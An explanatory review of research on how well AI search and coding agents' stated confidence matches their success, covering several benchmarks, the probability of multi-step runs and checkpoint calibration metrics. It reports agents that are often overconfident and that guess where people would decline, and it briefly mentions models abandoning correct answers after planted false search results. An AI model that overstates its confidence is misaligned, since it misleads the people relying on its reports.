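*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, April 2025) compared 15 language models without web access and nine AI search products on 289 Chinese questions. Ten annotators wrote the questions by starting from a specific fact, such as a name or a date, and combining several clues that together fit only that answer. One question asks for a television drama whose second female lead entered show business in 1993, whose first female lead is married to a man from Huzhou, and whose male lead performed at the Spring Festival Gala six years later. Each clue alone fits many dramas, but anyone who has the answer, *Love of Parents*, can check it against all three.

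The annotators rewrote a question if its answer appeared on the first page of results from Baidu, Bing or Google, or if GPT-4o and DeepSeek both found it easily with web search. They then tried to solve each other's questions and dropped 76 that took less than ten minutes. With the help of leading AI systems, they dropped another 115 that had more than one possible answer.

These filters remove questions that a simple search can answer, but not questions that a model can answer from memory. They therefore put search products at a disadvantage, especially those that search only once. DeepSeek's product is at a further disadvantage because the annotators used it as one of the filters.

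### Bare models and search products

People typed the questions into the search products' ordinary interfaces and copied the answers. Every system had to give an explanation, a short answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Zhou and colleagues calculated ECE with five bins.

BrowseComp-ZH concludes that search increases calibration error, citing DeepSeek-R1, whose error was 59 points without search and 65 with it. But the model's accuracy also fell, from 23.2% to 7.6%. At such low accuracy, nearly all the miscalibration is likely to be overconfidence, in which case mean confidence is roughly accuracy plus calibration error, or about 82% without search and 73% with it. The model was therefore probably about 10 points less confident with search, and its calibration got worse because its accuracy fell by even more.

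The last column of the table shows the same calculation for other systems. Deep Research's error is small enough that it could go in either direction, so the column gives a range of possible values.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Approximate mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models without search | 12.7 | 67 | 79 |
| Average of 9 search products | 17.3 | 49 | 67 |
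| DeepSeek-R1, no search | 23.2 | 59 | 82 |
| DeepSeek search, Deep Think mode | 7.6 | 65 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no search | 8.7 | 72 | 81 |
| DeepSeek search, standard mode | 4.8 | 66 | 71 |
| Doubao search, standard mode | 18.7 | 37 | 56 |
| Doubao search, Deep Search mode | 26.0 | 61 | 87 |
| OpenAI o1, no search | 29.1 | 52 | 81 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 42.9 | 9 | 34–52 |

On average, the search products were better calibrated than the bare models. OpenAI's Deep Research accounts for part of the difference, but the other eight products still had an average calibration error of 54, compared with 67 for the bare models. DeepSeek's results are mixed. Its standard search mode, which presumably used DeepSeek-V3, had a lower calibration error than DeepSeek-V3 without search.

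The best evidence in the table for the paper's view comes from two modes of Doubao, a ByteDance product. Its Deep Search mode was 7 points more accurate than its standard mode but apparently about 31 points more confident. However, both modes search the web, and they may differ in other ways.

### What differs besides search

The lower average for search products doesn't show that search improves calibration, because the products come from different companies and run different models with different training. Kimi, Yuanbao and DeepSeek searched once per question, while Deep Research, Perplexity and Doubao searched repeatedly.

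Zhou and colleagues also told the bare models, but not the search products, to give a specific answer from their own knowledge instead of refusing, which forced the bare models to guess. They note that search products follow instructions less precisely, so some replies may have lacked a stated confidence. The grading prompt for the bare models counted a missing confidence as 100%, but the paper gives no rule for the products, whose answers people extracted by hand.

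The interface can change the measured effect of search. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that turning search on lowered accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of safety questions, by 7.9 percentage points through a programming interface but by 1.5 points through a chat interface. Part of DeepSeek-R1's drop in accuracy may therefore come from switching between the two interfaces.

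Zhou and colleagues suggest instead that unreliable web pages overrode the model's correct knowledge. This can happen in newer models too. When Yang and colleagues planted false search results, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 abandoned a correct answer in 33% to 40% of cases. But DeepSeek's product must have failed at least two-thirds of the questions that DeepSeek-R1 got right, even though nobody planted false results. Bad pages alone probably don't explain such a large drop. Experiments like Kale's avoid this ambiguity because they keep the model and interface the same.

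### The same model with better and worse search

A fixed collection of documents allows a more controlled comparison. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides about 100,000 web pages for 830 of the BrowseComp questions, including pages that people had checked for the necessary evidence. It tests nine models with two search engines. BM25 matches words, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a neural network to match meaning and finds much more of the evidence.

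In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made the search harder by keeping the questions in English but translating most of the evidence, using one of 11 other languages for each question.

| Change | Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better search engine | GPT-5 | 55.9 → 70.1 | 13.5 → 9.1 |
| Better search engine | o3 | 49.3 → 63.5 | 12.6 → 16.8 |
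| Better search engine | GPT-4.1 | 14.6 → 35.4 | 69.0 → 54.7 |
| Better search engine | Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 → 36.1 | 22.0 → 12.8 |
| Translated evidence | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7 → 42.3 | 11.9 → 19.4 |
| Translated evidence | gpt-oss-120b | 38.1 → 15.2 | 42.5 → 57.5 |

With the better search engine, calibration error fell for seven of the nine models, but in each case by less than accuracy rose. If most of the error was overconfidence, these models also became more confident. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 21 points and its calibration error fell by 14, so its mean confidence probably rose by about 7 points. This estimate is rough because Chen and colleagues used the root-mean-square form of calibration error. Calibration error rose for o3 and Qwen3-32B, which suggests that their confidence increased by more than their accuracy.

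Translation, by contrast, made all four models that Lu and colleagues tested less accurate and less well calibrated, but calibration error rose by less than accuracy fell. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy dropped by 22 points, and its mean confidence probably dropped by about 15. These models seem to adjust their confidence to the quality of the search, but usually not enough. The small search-trained model in the previous section barely adjusted its confidence.

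More searching and reading barely changed calibration in two further tests by Chen and colleagues. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents instead of reading only the first 512 tokens raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%, but its calibration error stayed near 54. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its searches from about 2 to 18 per question and its accuracy from 24.9% to 42.9%, but its calibration error stayed near 41. In both cases, confidence probably rose about as much as accuracy, so the models remained as overconfident as before.

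### Using confidence to decide when to try again

Even badly calibrated confidence can be useful if it tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, October 2025) tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, on BrowseComp. The prompt told the models never to reply that they couldn't find an answer, so low confidence was their main way to signal a guess.

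Both models were very overconfident. DeepSeek-V3.1, the better of the two, was right about 30% of the time overall, and only 53% of the time when it gave 90% to 94% confidence. But almost no answers below 70% confidence were right, while accuracy above 95% confidence was more than double the overall average. The percentages were therefore far too high to take literally, but fairly useful for separating likely answers from unlikely ones.

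BrowseConf uses this ranking to decide when an agent should try again:

1. The agent researches the question and gives an answer with a confidence.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the system accepts the answer.
3. If not, the agent starts again, up to a maximum of ten attempts.
4. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the system returns the answer with the highest confidence.

Ou and colleagues set the threshold with 500 questions from a different set. They chose the lowest confidence at which the accepted answers were at least k% more accurate, in relative terms, than all answers overall. If overall accuracy is 30% and k is 20, for example, the accepted answers must be at least 36% accurate. The method doesn't require calibrated confidence, because recalibration that preserved the order of the answers would move the threshold but leave the system's decisions unchanged.

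In one example, the agent had to name a short film about a bullied high school student from clues about its director's family and career. Its first attempt took 71 steps and gave the wrong film, *Dead Kids*, with 82% confidence, which was below the threshold, so the agent started again. The second attempt took 18 steps and gave the right film, *Lipstick*, with 96% confidence.

The researchers also tested two versions that carry information from one attempt to the next. In one, the agent starts the next attempt with a summary of what it has found. In the other, it gets a list of the rejected answers and an instruction not to repeat them unless they turn out to be correct. The table compares two versions of BrowseConf with simpler methods on BrowseComp, with the average number of attempts in parentheses.

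| Method | gpt-oss-120b accuracy (%) | DeepSeek-V3.1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 33.8 (1) | 29.5 (1) |
| Most common answer in ten attempts | 47.5 (10) | 36.7 (10) |
| Same vote, weighted by confidence | 52.2 (10) | 38.7 (10) |
| BrowseConf, starting from scratch | 52.1 (3.8) | 41.3 (5.7) |
| BrowseConf, with rejected answers | 54.5 (3.9) | 41.8 (5.7) |

BrowseConf matched or beat the voting methods with far fewer attempts, though not in every case. On BrowseComp-ZH, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 59.9% by voting and between 53.4% and 59.2% with the three versions of BrowseConf. Better selection among attempts could also improve accuracy, since with gpt-oss-120b at least one of ten attempts was right on 70.3% of the BrowseComp questions.

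Stopping at the first confident answer can make the final confidence less trustworthy, because retrying this way also selects for confident mistakes. Suppose an agent can't solve a question, and each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a wrong answer with confidence above the threshold. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Confidence that is well calibrated for single attempts could therefore be too high after several retries. Carrying information from one attempt to the next may add to the problem. Ou and colleagues warn that a summary of a wrong first attempt can make the agent overconfident in the same answer.

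### Newer models

Scores on BrowseComp are much higher now than in these experiments. *Bathys*, a November 2026 paper on search agents, lists 75.5% for Agents-A1, an open model with 35 billion parameters. GPT-5.5 reportedly scored 84.4%, which leaves little room for overconfidence, so harder questions are again a better test of it.

*K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, June 2026) reports more recent calibration figures. Native Korean speakers checked its 300 questions about Korean subjects, each of which requires at least four steps or combines at least four clues. Every model used the same search engine and could search up to ten times per question, so differences in search access don't explain the results. The researchers calculated ECE with five bins. The last column gives the highest mean confidence consistent with each model's accuracy and ECE.

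| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Highest possible mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7 | 32 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.7 | 38 | 69 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.7 | 27 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0 | 18 | 48 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.3 | 24 | 47 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 11.3 | 57 | 68 |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best calibrated. GPT-5.4-mini, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had almost the same accuracy, yet their calibration errors ranged from 18 to 38. This spread must therefore come from how the models state their confidence. The study didn't test the models without search, so it can't show whether search raised or lowered that confidence.

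In a small comparison, GPT-5.5 guessed more readily than people did. Four Korean speakers tried 60 questions, half of them from a separate AI-written set, using search engines and up to 30 minutes per question. They got 9 right and 7 wrong, and left 44 unanswered. On the same questions, GPT-5.5 got 26 right and 24 wrong, and declined 10. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 71% rather than declining, compared with 14% for the people.

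The number of searches an agent makes can also indicate how reliable its answer is. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.1 searches when it was right and 9.2 when it was wrong, and most of the other models showed a similar difference. In September 2026, Sánchez found a related pattern in newer models that searched a folder of financial documents instead of the web. GPT-5.6-sol was right 88% of the time when it chose to answer, but 44% of the time when it had to answer after its search budget ran out. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 87% and 72%. A system that records an agent's searches could use these signals alongside the agent's stated confidence.

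## Mathematical results on confidence over several steps

The tests of search agents score one confidence per run, which the agent states with its final answer. An agent can also state its confidence at each step, so that a person or program could intervene before a mistake does damage. Agents often don't meet the conditions under which multiplying these step confidences gives the chance that the whole run will succeed.

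### Calibration of a step and of a whole run

Lin and colleagues define two kinds of calibration. An agent has step-level calibration if, among the steps to which it gives confidence p, a share p succeed:

Pr(step t succeeds | confidence in step t = p) = p

This is the ordinary definition of calibration, applied to steps instead of answers. A step succeeds if it achieves its own goal, such as finding the right file.

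Trajectory-level calibration concerns the final outcome. At a checkpoint, meaning a chosen point during the run, the agent estimates the probability r that the run will eventually succeed. Among the runs with that estimate, a share r should succeed:

Pr(run succeeds | estimate after step t = r) = r

This must hold at each checkpoint separately, counting only the runs that get that far. The restriction matters because longer runs are often more likely to fail. An agent that always states a 70% chance of success could be calibrated at step 1 and much too optimistic at step 20, when most of the easy tasks are finished.

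### The coin example

Lin and colleagues prove with an example that the first kind of calibration does not guarantee the second. In the example, a run has two steps and succeeds only if both do. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent always states 50% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated about each step. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25%.

Now suppose one coin toss decides both steps. If both succeed on heads and fail on tails, the run succeeds 50% of the time. If the first succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the run never succeeds. Each step's confidence is 50% in both cases, so the product is 25%, which is wrong in both. No formula that uses only the two confidences can be right in both cases, because it would give the same answer for each.

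### Correlated steps

The missing information is how the outcomes of the steps are related. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, it takes the form of a single number, the correlation ρ:

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If the correlation ρ between the success of two steps is 0, the chance that both succeed is exactly the product of their individual chances. For two steps that each succeed 90% of the time with a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855, where 0.3 is the standard deviation of each step's outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

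If steps tend to fail together, multiplying their probabilities of success underestimates the chance that the whole run succeeds. In 100 two-step runs where each step has a 90% chance of success, 20 of the 200 steps fail on average, whatever the correlation. If the steps are independent, one run contains two failures and 18 contain one, so 19 runs fail. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 runs contain two failures and 9 contain one, so only 14.5 runs fail.

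If two steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is at most the smaller of the two and at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 (or 0, if that is negative). For two steps at 90%, it must lie between 80% and 90%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 81%, which can therefore be up to 9 points too low but only up to 1 point too high.

Differences in task difficulty are a likely source of positive correlation between steps. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with steps that always succeed, and half are hard, with steps that each succeed half the time. An agent that can't tell them apart would be calibrated if it stated 75% for every step. Multiplying the stated confidence for two steps gives 56%, but the true success rate is 62.5%, the average of 100% and 25%. If the agent could recognize the hard tasks and state 50% for each step on those and 100% on the others, the products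 would match the true success rates.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) mistakenly argue in *Beyond pass@1* that positively correlated errors push success on long tasks below the product of the steps' success probabilities, and they derive an upper limit for it. For the two steps at 90% with a correlation of 0.5, their limit is about 0.783, which is below the true value of 0.855. Correlation does increase the variation in the number of failed steps, as they say, but this means more runs with no failures as well as more runs with several. Success may still fall faster than the product on long tasks if, for example, the individual steps are harder.

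Even a strong-looking link between errors may have little effect on the chance that a whole chain is correct. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that reasoning models lost track of a problem's state 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one. If each step's error rate depended only on whether the previous step was correct, about 53% of 20-step chains would contain no error, compared with 51% if steps were independent and the overall error rate were the same.

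With three or more steps, each step's chance of success and the correlation between every pair are not enough to determine the chance that all the steps succeed. Suppose that two separate fair coin tosses decide the first two steps, and the third succeeds only when the first two have the same outcome. Each step has a 50% chance of success and every pair is uncorrelated. Multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%, but the true chance that all three succeed is 25%. If the third step instead succeeds only when the first two differ, every pair is still uncorrelated, but the chance that all three succeed is 0.

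### The chain rule

A product does give the right answer if it uses different probabilities. Let q₂ be the chance that step 2 succeeds given that step 1 succeeded, q₃ the chance that step 3 succeeds given that steps 1 and 2 both did, and so on. Then:

Pr(all T steps succeed) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly however the steps are related. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the second step succeeds 95% of the time after a successful first step, so both steps succeed with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. In the coin example, the second factor is 1 if the steps always succeed together and 0 if they never do.

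To state the conditional probabilities that the chain rule requires, an agent would have to assume at each step that all earlier steps were correct. Its stated confidences may differ from these probabilities even if they are calibrated at the step level, because step-level calibration compares confidence with the success rate of all steps, including those taken after an earlier mistake.

Lin and colleagues also derive how far the two probabilities can differ. Let pₖ be the overall success rate of step k, Rₖ₋₁ the chance that all earlier steps succeeded, and ρₖ the correlation between success at step k and success at all earlier steps. Then:

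qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

The last factor grows as an error-free run becomes less likely, so a weak correlation matters more late in a long run. With a success rate of 90% and a correlation of 0.1, the difference is 1 percentage point when 90% of runs are still error-free, 3 points when half are, and 9 points when 10% are.

The sum of the absolute values of these differences is an upper limit on the error from multiplying overall success rates. This limit is useful mainly for short runs. In an example with 20 steps and a conditional success rate of 90%, it exceeds 1 once the correlation reaches about 0.13, and is then uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

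Conditional probabilities are also hard to estimate from data, because few long runs remain free of errors. If a run with no errors so far has a 10% chance of an error at each step, only about 135 of 1,000 runs reach step 20 without one.

Overconfidence about individual steps is a separate problem, and multiplication makes it worse. If ten independent steps each succeed 90% of the time and the agent states 95% for each, the product is 60% but the true success rate is 35%. Positive correlation between steps has the opposite effect, making the product too low, so it can't explain a product that is far too high. In that case, the step confidences are the first thing to check.

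### A test with 20 subtasks

Some real agents do much better on long tasks than they would if each step succeeded or failed independently. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on software subtasks such as renewing an expired login or repairing a rejected request, both one at a time and in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks. If steps were independent, it would pass about 35% of the chains of 20, but it actually passed 72.7%. The margin of error is wide because there were only 11 different chains of that length, but even its lower end, 45.5%, is above 35%.

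Part of this difference comes from the grading. The grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier results it depends on, so a run can pass without completing every subtask. Excluding two sets of tasks that no model solved at full length, successful runs on the longest chains typically took only 14 tool calls. Wan and colleagues think correlation explains some of the rest, because a model that handles the early parts of a chain tends to handle the later ones. The test can't show how much each explanation contributes. It also didn't measure stated confidence, so it is evidence about the product rule and not about calibration.

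### What counts as a successful step

The results so far assume that one failed step ruins the whole run. Under that assumption, even a reliable agent is likely to fail a long task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent with an independent 99% chance of getting each step right has a less than even chance of completing 69 steps without an error.

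But agents can often retry. Wang and colleagues cite SWE-agent, an early coding agent whose edits with GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time. That rate fell to 57.2% after a failed edit.

Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much recovery from errors can matter. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of developing one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. After 100 steps, about 5% of runs are error-free if the agent never repairs errors, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step. These rates are illustrative, not measured, but they show why multiplying step success rates can give a badly wrong estimate for an agent that checks its work.

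Lin and colleagues describe an alternative label that marks a step as successful if the run can still succeed afterwards. A failed search that the agent can repeat then counts as a success, while deleting the only copy of a needed file counts as a failure, even if that was the step's goal. With this label, a run succeeds exactly when all its steps do, so the assumption about failed steps is true by definition.

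The new label also rules out one of the two cases in the coin example. If the two steps exclude each other, success is never possible after the first step, so 50% confidence in that step is no longer calibrated. The label still doesn't make multiplication valid, although Lin and colleagues conclude that it removes the problem altogether. If both steps succeed on heads, both are still successful half the time under the new label, and the product is still 25% instead of 50%. The label does make multiplying unnecessary, because the last step is successful only if the whole run is, so calibrated confidence in the last step is also calibrated confidence in the run.

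This label is hard to apply in practice because nobody can observe during a run whether success is still possible. Researchers can estimate the chance of success by restarting the agent many times from the same point, as Park and colleagues did with partial solutions to mathematics problems. This takes a lot of computation, and it may be impossible if the agent has already sent an email or made a payment. The label can also be too broad. If an agent can undo every action, success may remain possible in principle until time runs out, even if the agent is far off track.

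### Calibration at checkpoints

Trajectory-level calibration avoids these difficulties because it needs only the final outcome of each run, with no labels for individual steps and no assumption about retries. Lin and colleagues propose measuring it with trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). At several checkpoints in each run, the agent estimates its chance of eventual success. TC-ECE is the ordinary ECE of these estimates pooled across all runs, with each estimate compared with the final outcome of its run.

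Pooling checkpoints in this way can hide large errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. Fifty end quickly, and all of them succeed. The other 50 reach step 20, and 20 of those succeed, for a total of 70 successes. The agent gives itself a 60% chance of success at both step 1 and step 20.

| Checkpoint | Estimates | Mean estimate (%) | Runs that succeed (%) | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 100 | 60 | 70 | −0.10 |
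| Step 20 | 50 | 60 | 40 | +0.20 |
| Both together | 150 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The pooled TC-ECE is 0, although the agent is underconfident at the start and badly overconfident later, when a warning would be most useful. A single recalibration rule can't correct this, because a stated confidence of 60% should become 70% at step 1 and 40% at step 20. Lin and colleagues found a shift in this direction in real agent runs.

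They also recommend reporting the error at each checkpoint, with the average and the largest of these errors, here 0.15 and 0.20. Few runs reach the latest checkpoints, so the small-sample bias of binned ECE can make the largest error exceed the pooled one by chance. The signed gap is also needed because it is less sensitive to small samples and shows whether confidence is too high or too low.

The result also depends on how much weight long runs get. In the table, a run that reaches step 20 counts twice. If every run counts equally, the success rate in the bin is 70% and TC-ECE is 0.10 instead of 0. Lin and colleagues report both versions.

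Estimates from the same run share one outcome, so 150 checkpoints from 100 runs give less information than 150 separate runs. Margins of error should come from resampling whole runs. The rule for choosing checkpoints must also be independent of the estimates. For example, if an agent stops whenever its confidence is low, the late checkpoints will come only from runs in which its confidence had stayed high.

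*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reduces the step confidences in a run to one number, either the last, the lowest or the average, and compares it with the outcome. Suppose an agent states 95% for nine of its ten steps and 50% for one in the middle. The last confidence is 95%, the lowest is 50% and the average is 90.5%, while the product is 32%. If every step must succeed and the confidences are right, the run's chance of success is at most the lowest confidence, so the last and the average are far too high. Any of the three could still be useful for ranking runs by how likely they are to succeed.

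### A common framework for answers and agent runs

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes uncertainty in a more general way that covers single answers, reasoning chains and agent runs. A run begins with a task and a user's request. At each turn, the agent takes an action, such as calling a tool or asking a question, and receives an observation, such as the tool's result or the user's reply. The environment, which includes the conversation record and any databases, changes according to fixed rules.

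The probability of a particular run is the product of the probabilities of its actions and observations, each given what came before. If uncertainty is the negative logarithm of probability, or the average of this quantity (entropy), the product becomes a sum:

U(run) = U(task and request) + Σ [U(actionᵢ) + U(observationᵢ)]

Each term after the first is conditional on the earlier part of the run. A single answer is the case with one action and no observations. Its total uncertainty is the request's uncertainty plus the answer's, and most research on single answers measures only the answer's. A reasoning chain has several actions but no observations. Some methods for these chains add up the uncertainty of all the steps, while others use the most uncertain step or a weighted average.

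This sum resembles the chain rule for successful steps, but its terms depend on how predictable each action and observation is, not on whether the action is right. A travel agent that is equally likely to ask first about dates or about the budget adds uncertainty at that step, even though either question would work. Oh and colleagues list this as an open problem.

They call an agent calibrated if its successful runs have lower uncertainty on average than its failed ones. This is much weaker than calibration in the usual sense. Averages of 1.9 for successful runs and 2.0 for failed ones would satisfy it, even if the two groups overlapped almost completely and neither number corresponded to a probability of success.

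The sum also can't fall during a run, because no term is negative. Asking a customer for the travel dates adds terms for an action and an observation, even though the reply makes a correct booking more likely. An estimate of eventual success, by contrast, can rise after the same reply. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, focused on this problem and proposed a model in which gathering information reduces uncertainty. The current version keeps that proposal in an appendix.

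## Coding agents asked whether a task will succeed

Software tasks are well suited to testing an agent's confidence in a whole run, because each run can be given a clear pass or fail result. In the widely used SWE-bench format, an agent gets a code repository and a description of a problem, and edits the code to fix it. The resulting set of changes, called a patch, succeeds if it passes tests that the agent never sees. An agent that could tell when it was likely to fail could decline a task, stop early or send its patch to a human reviewer.

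In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench in which the average fix changes about 107 lines in four files. At several stages of the work, a second agent running the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. The second agent had read-only access to the repository.

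### Before, during and after the work

Before the work, the estimating agent reads the task and explores the repository, but it can't run code or change files. During the work, it reads the record of the run after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, considers whether the approach is sound and looks for signs of confusion. After the work, it reviews the finished patch in the modified repository. In another version of this review, it is prompted to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

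The table shows the average estimates. Those before the work and after the bug search are the pass rate plus the reported signed gap.

| Average estimated chance of success (%) | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| 25% of the way through | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| 50% of the way through | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| 75% of the way through | 47 | 67 | 17 |
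| After the work | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| After the work, looking for bugs first | 61 | 62 | 47 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 35 | 22 | 27 |

All but one of these averages are above the model's pass rate. Gemini's estimates before the work were so close to 100% that they could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks. All the Brier scores before and after the work were worse than 0.25, the score for saying 50% every time.

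Favoritism toward a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a comparison with 25 examples, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, which Kaddour and colleagues interpret as self-preference. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. GPT's patches passed more often in the main experiment, so both models' ratings may reflect a real difference in quality, although their estimates were still much too high.

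### A convincing patch that failed

For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made after it, when the agent could see the patch. AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. The differences could be due to chance, because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. For GPT, the 95% intervals were 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

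Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how difficult the task is. In one of their examples, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success. It thought the main risk was having to find the exact name that Chromium, the underlying browser engine, uses for the setting without an outside reference to check. After the work, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82% because the patch added the setting, handled different software versions and appeared logically sound. The patch failed.

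The example shows how a reviewer can mistake tidy code for correct code, but not how often this happens. The earlier estimate of 45% was above all three models' pass rates, so it wasn't especially pessimistic.

Combining GPT's estimates from before and after the work showed that better ranking can come with worse calibration. Using the higher of the two estimates raised AUROC to 0.68, the best result in the study, but increased overconfidence to 44 points. Using the lower one reduced overconfidence to 29 points, with an AUROC of 0.57.

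### Falling confidence during the work

Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, a pattern that Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". It fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's estimates fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 points in failed ones. A system that stopped runs after a large drop in Claude's confidence would therefore have stopped many that were going to succeed.

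GPT's ECE improved from 0.32 at the first checkpoint to 0.19 at the last, but its AUROC was 0.53 at both. Its estimates moved closer to the low pass rate without becoming more useful for distinguishing runs that would pass from runs that would fail. Claude's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64, so its later estimates may have been somewhat informative, although it had only 22 successful runs.

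Claude's average estimate then jumped from 17% at the last checkpoint to 61% after the work. The jump could come from the change in evidence or the change in instructions. During the work, the agent read an unfinished run and looked for signs of confusion, while afterwards it reviewed a complete patch.

Early doubts may also be uninformative because the start of a run says little about how it will end. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) found that trained predictors, given the first 20,000 tokens of coding runs, did no better than chance at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task. By the end of a run, a measure of how much of the reference fix the agent had covered reached an AUROC of 0.62. Comparing attempts at the same task is a stricter test than ranking runs on different tasks, where a predictor can improve its score by recognizing which tasks are hard.

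### Looking for bugs first

An agent given an ordinary review prompt judges whether the patch is correct. Under the bug-finding prompt, the agent must look for problems, such as unusual inputs and gaps in the fix, and report them before estimating the chance of success. The bug-finding prompt reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

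In one case, a failing patch for the book catalog Open Library added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a search retrieves. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the results, and gave it 25%. But the bug-finding prompt doesn't always expose a bad patch. In another example, the ordinary reviewer gave a failing patch 92% and the bug-finding reviewer still gave it 85%.

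Lowering every estimate would improve calibration here, so Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the estimates fell more for failed patches than for successful ones. The prompt lowered GPT's estimates almost equally, by 12 points for failed patches and 11 for successful ones. Gemini's fell by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. AUROC also rose for Gemini and Claude, but these differences could be due to chance.

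For GPT, recalibrating the ordinary estimates with Platt scaling worked better than the bug-finding prompt and reduced ECE to 0.01. But recalibration leaves the ranking unchanged, and because the AUROC is only 0.58, a user learns little more from the corrected estimates than that about 35% of GPT's patches pass. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found the same limit in other code-writing models. Recalibration corrected the size of the overconfidence, but good and bad outputs still had overlapping scores.

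The ECE of 0.01 may also be too low, since chance alone would usually produce a larger value with only 100 tasks. The paper doesn't mention separate data for fitting the correction, so the researchers may have fitted and scored it on the same tasks.

The bug-finding prompt also made the three models agree less often. An estimate above 50% counts here as a prediction of success. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right. Kaddour and colleagues regard this as productive disagreement. Some of the improvement in accuracy probably comes from the lower estimates, since predicting failure is usually right when most patches fail.

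### Predicting success before trying

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, began with a simpler case. They showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench and asked them to estimate their chance of solving each in a single attempt. The researchers warned in the prompt that a wrong prediction of success could lead to a very serious mistake. The models then attempted the tasks separately. Extended reasoning was turned off, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its estimate.

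Every model was overconfident, but most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Newer and more capable Claude models were less overconfident than older ones and tended to rank tasks better. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

In a second experiment, the models could learn from their results. Each model received nine job offers in a row, each paying $1 for correct code and costing $1 for wrong code. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether it had passed. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 such sequences. Half the tasks were solvable, so a model that accepted every offer would earn nothing on average, while one that predicted its success perfectly would average 50 cents per offer.

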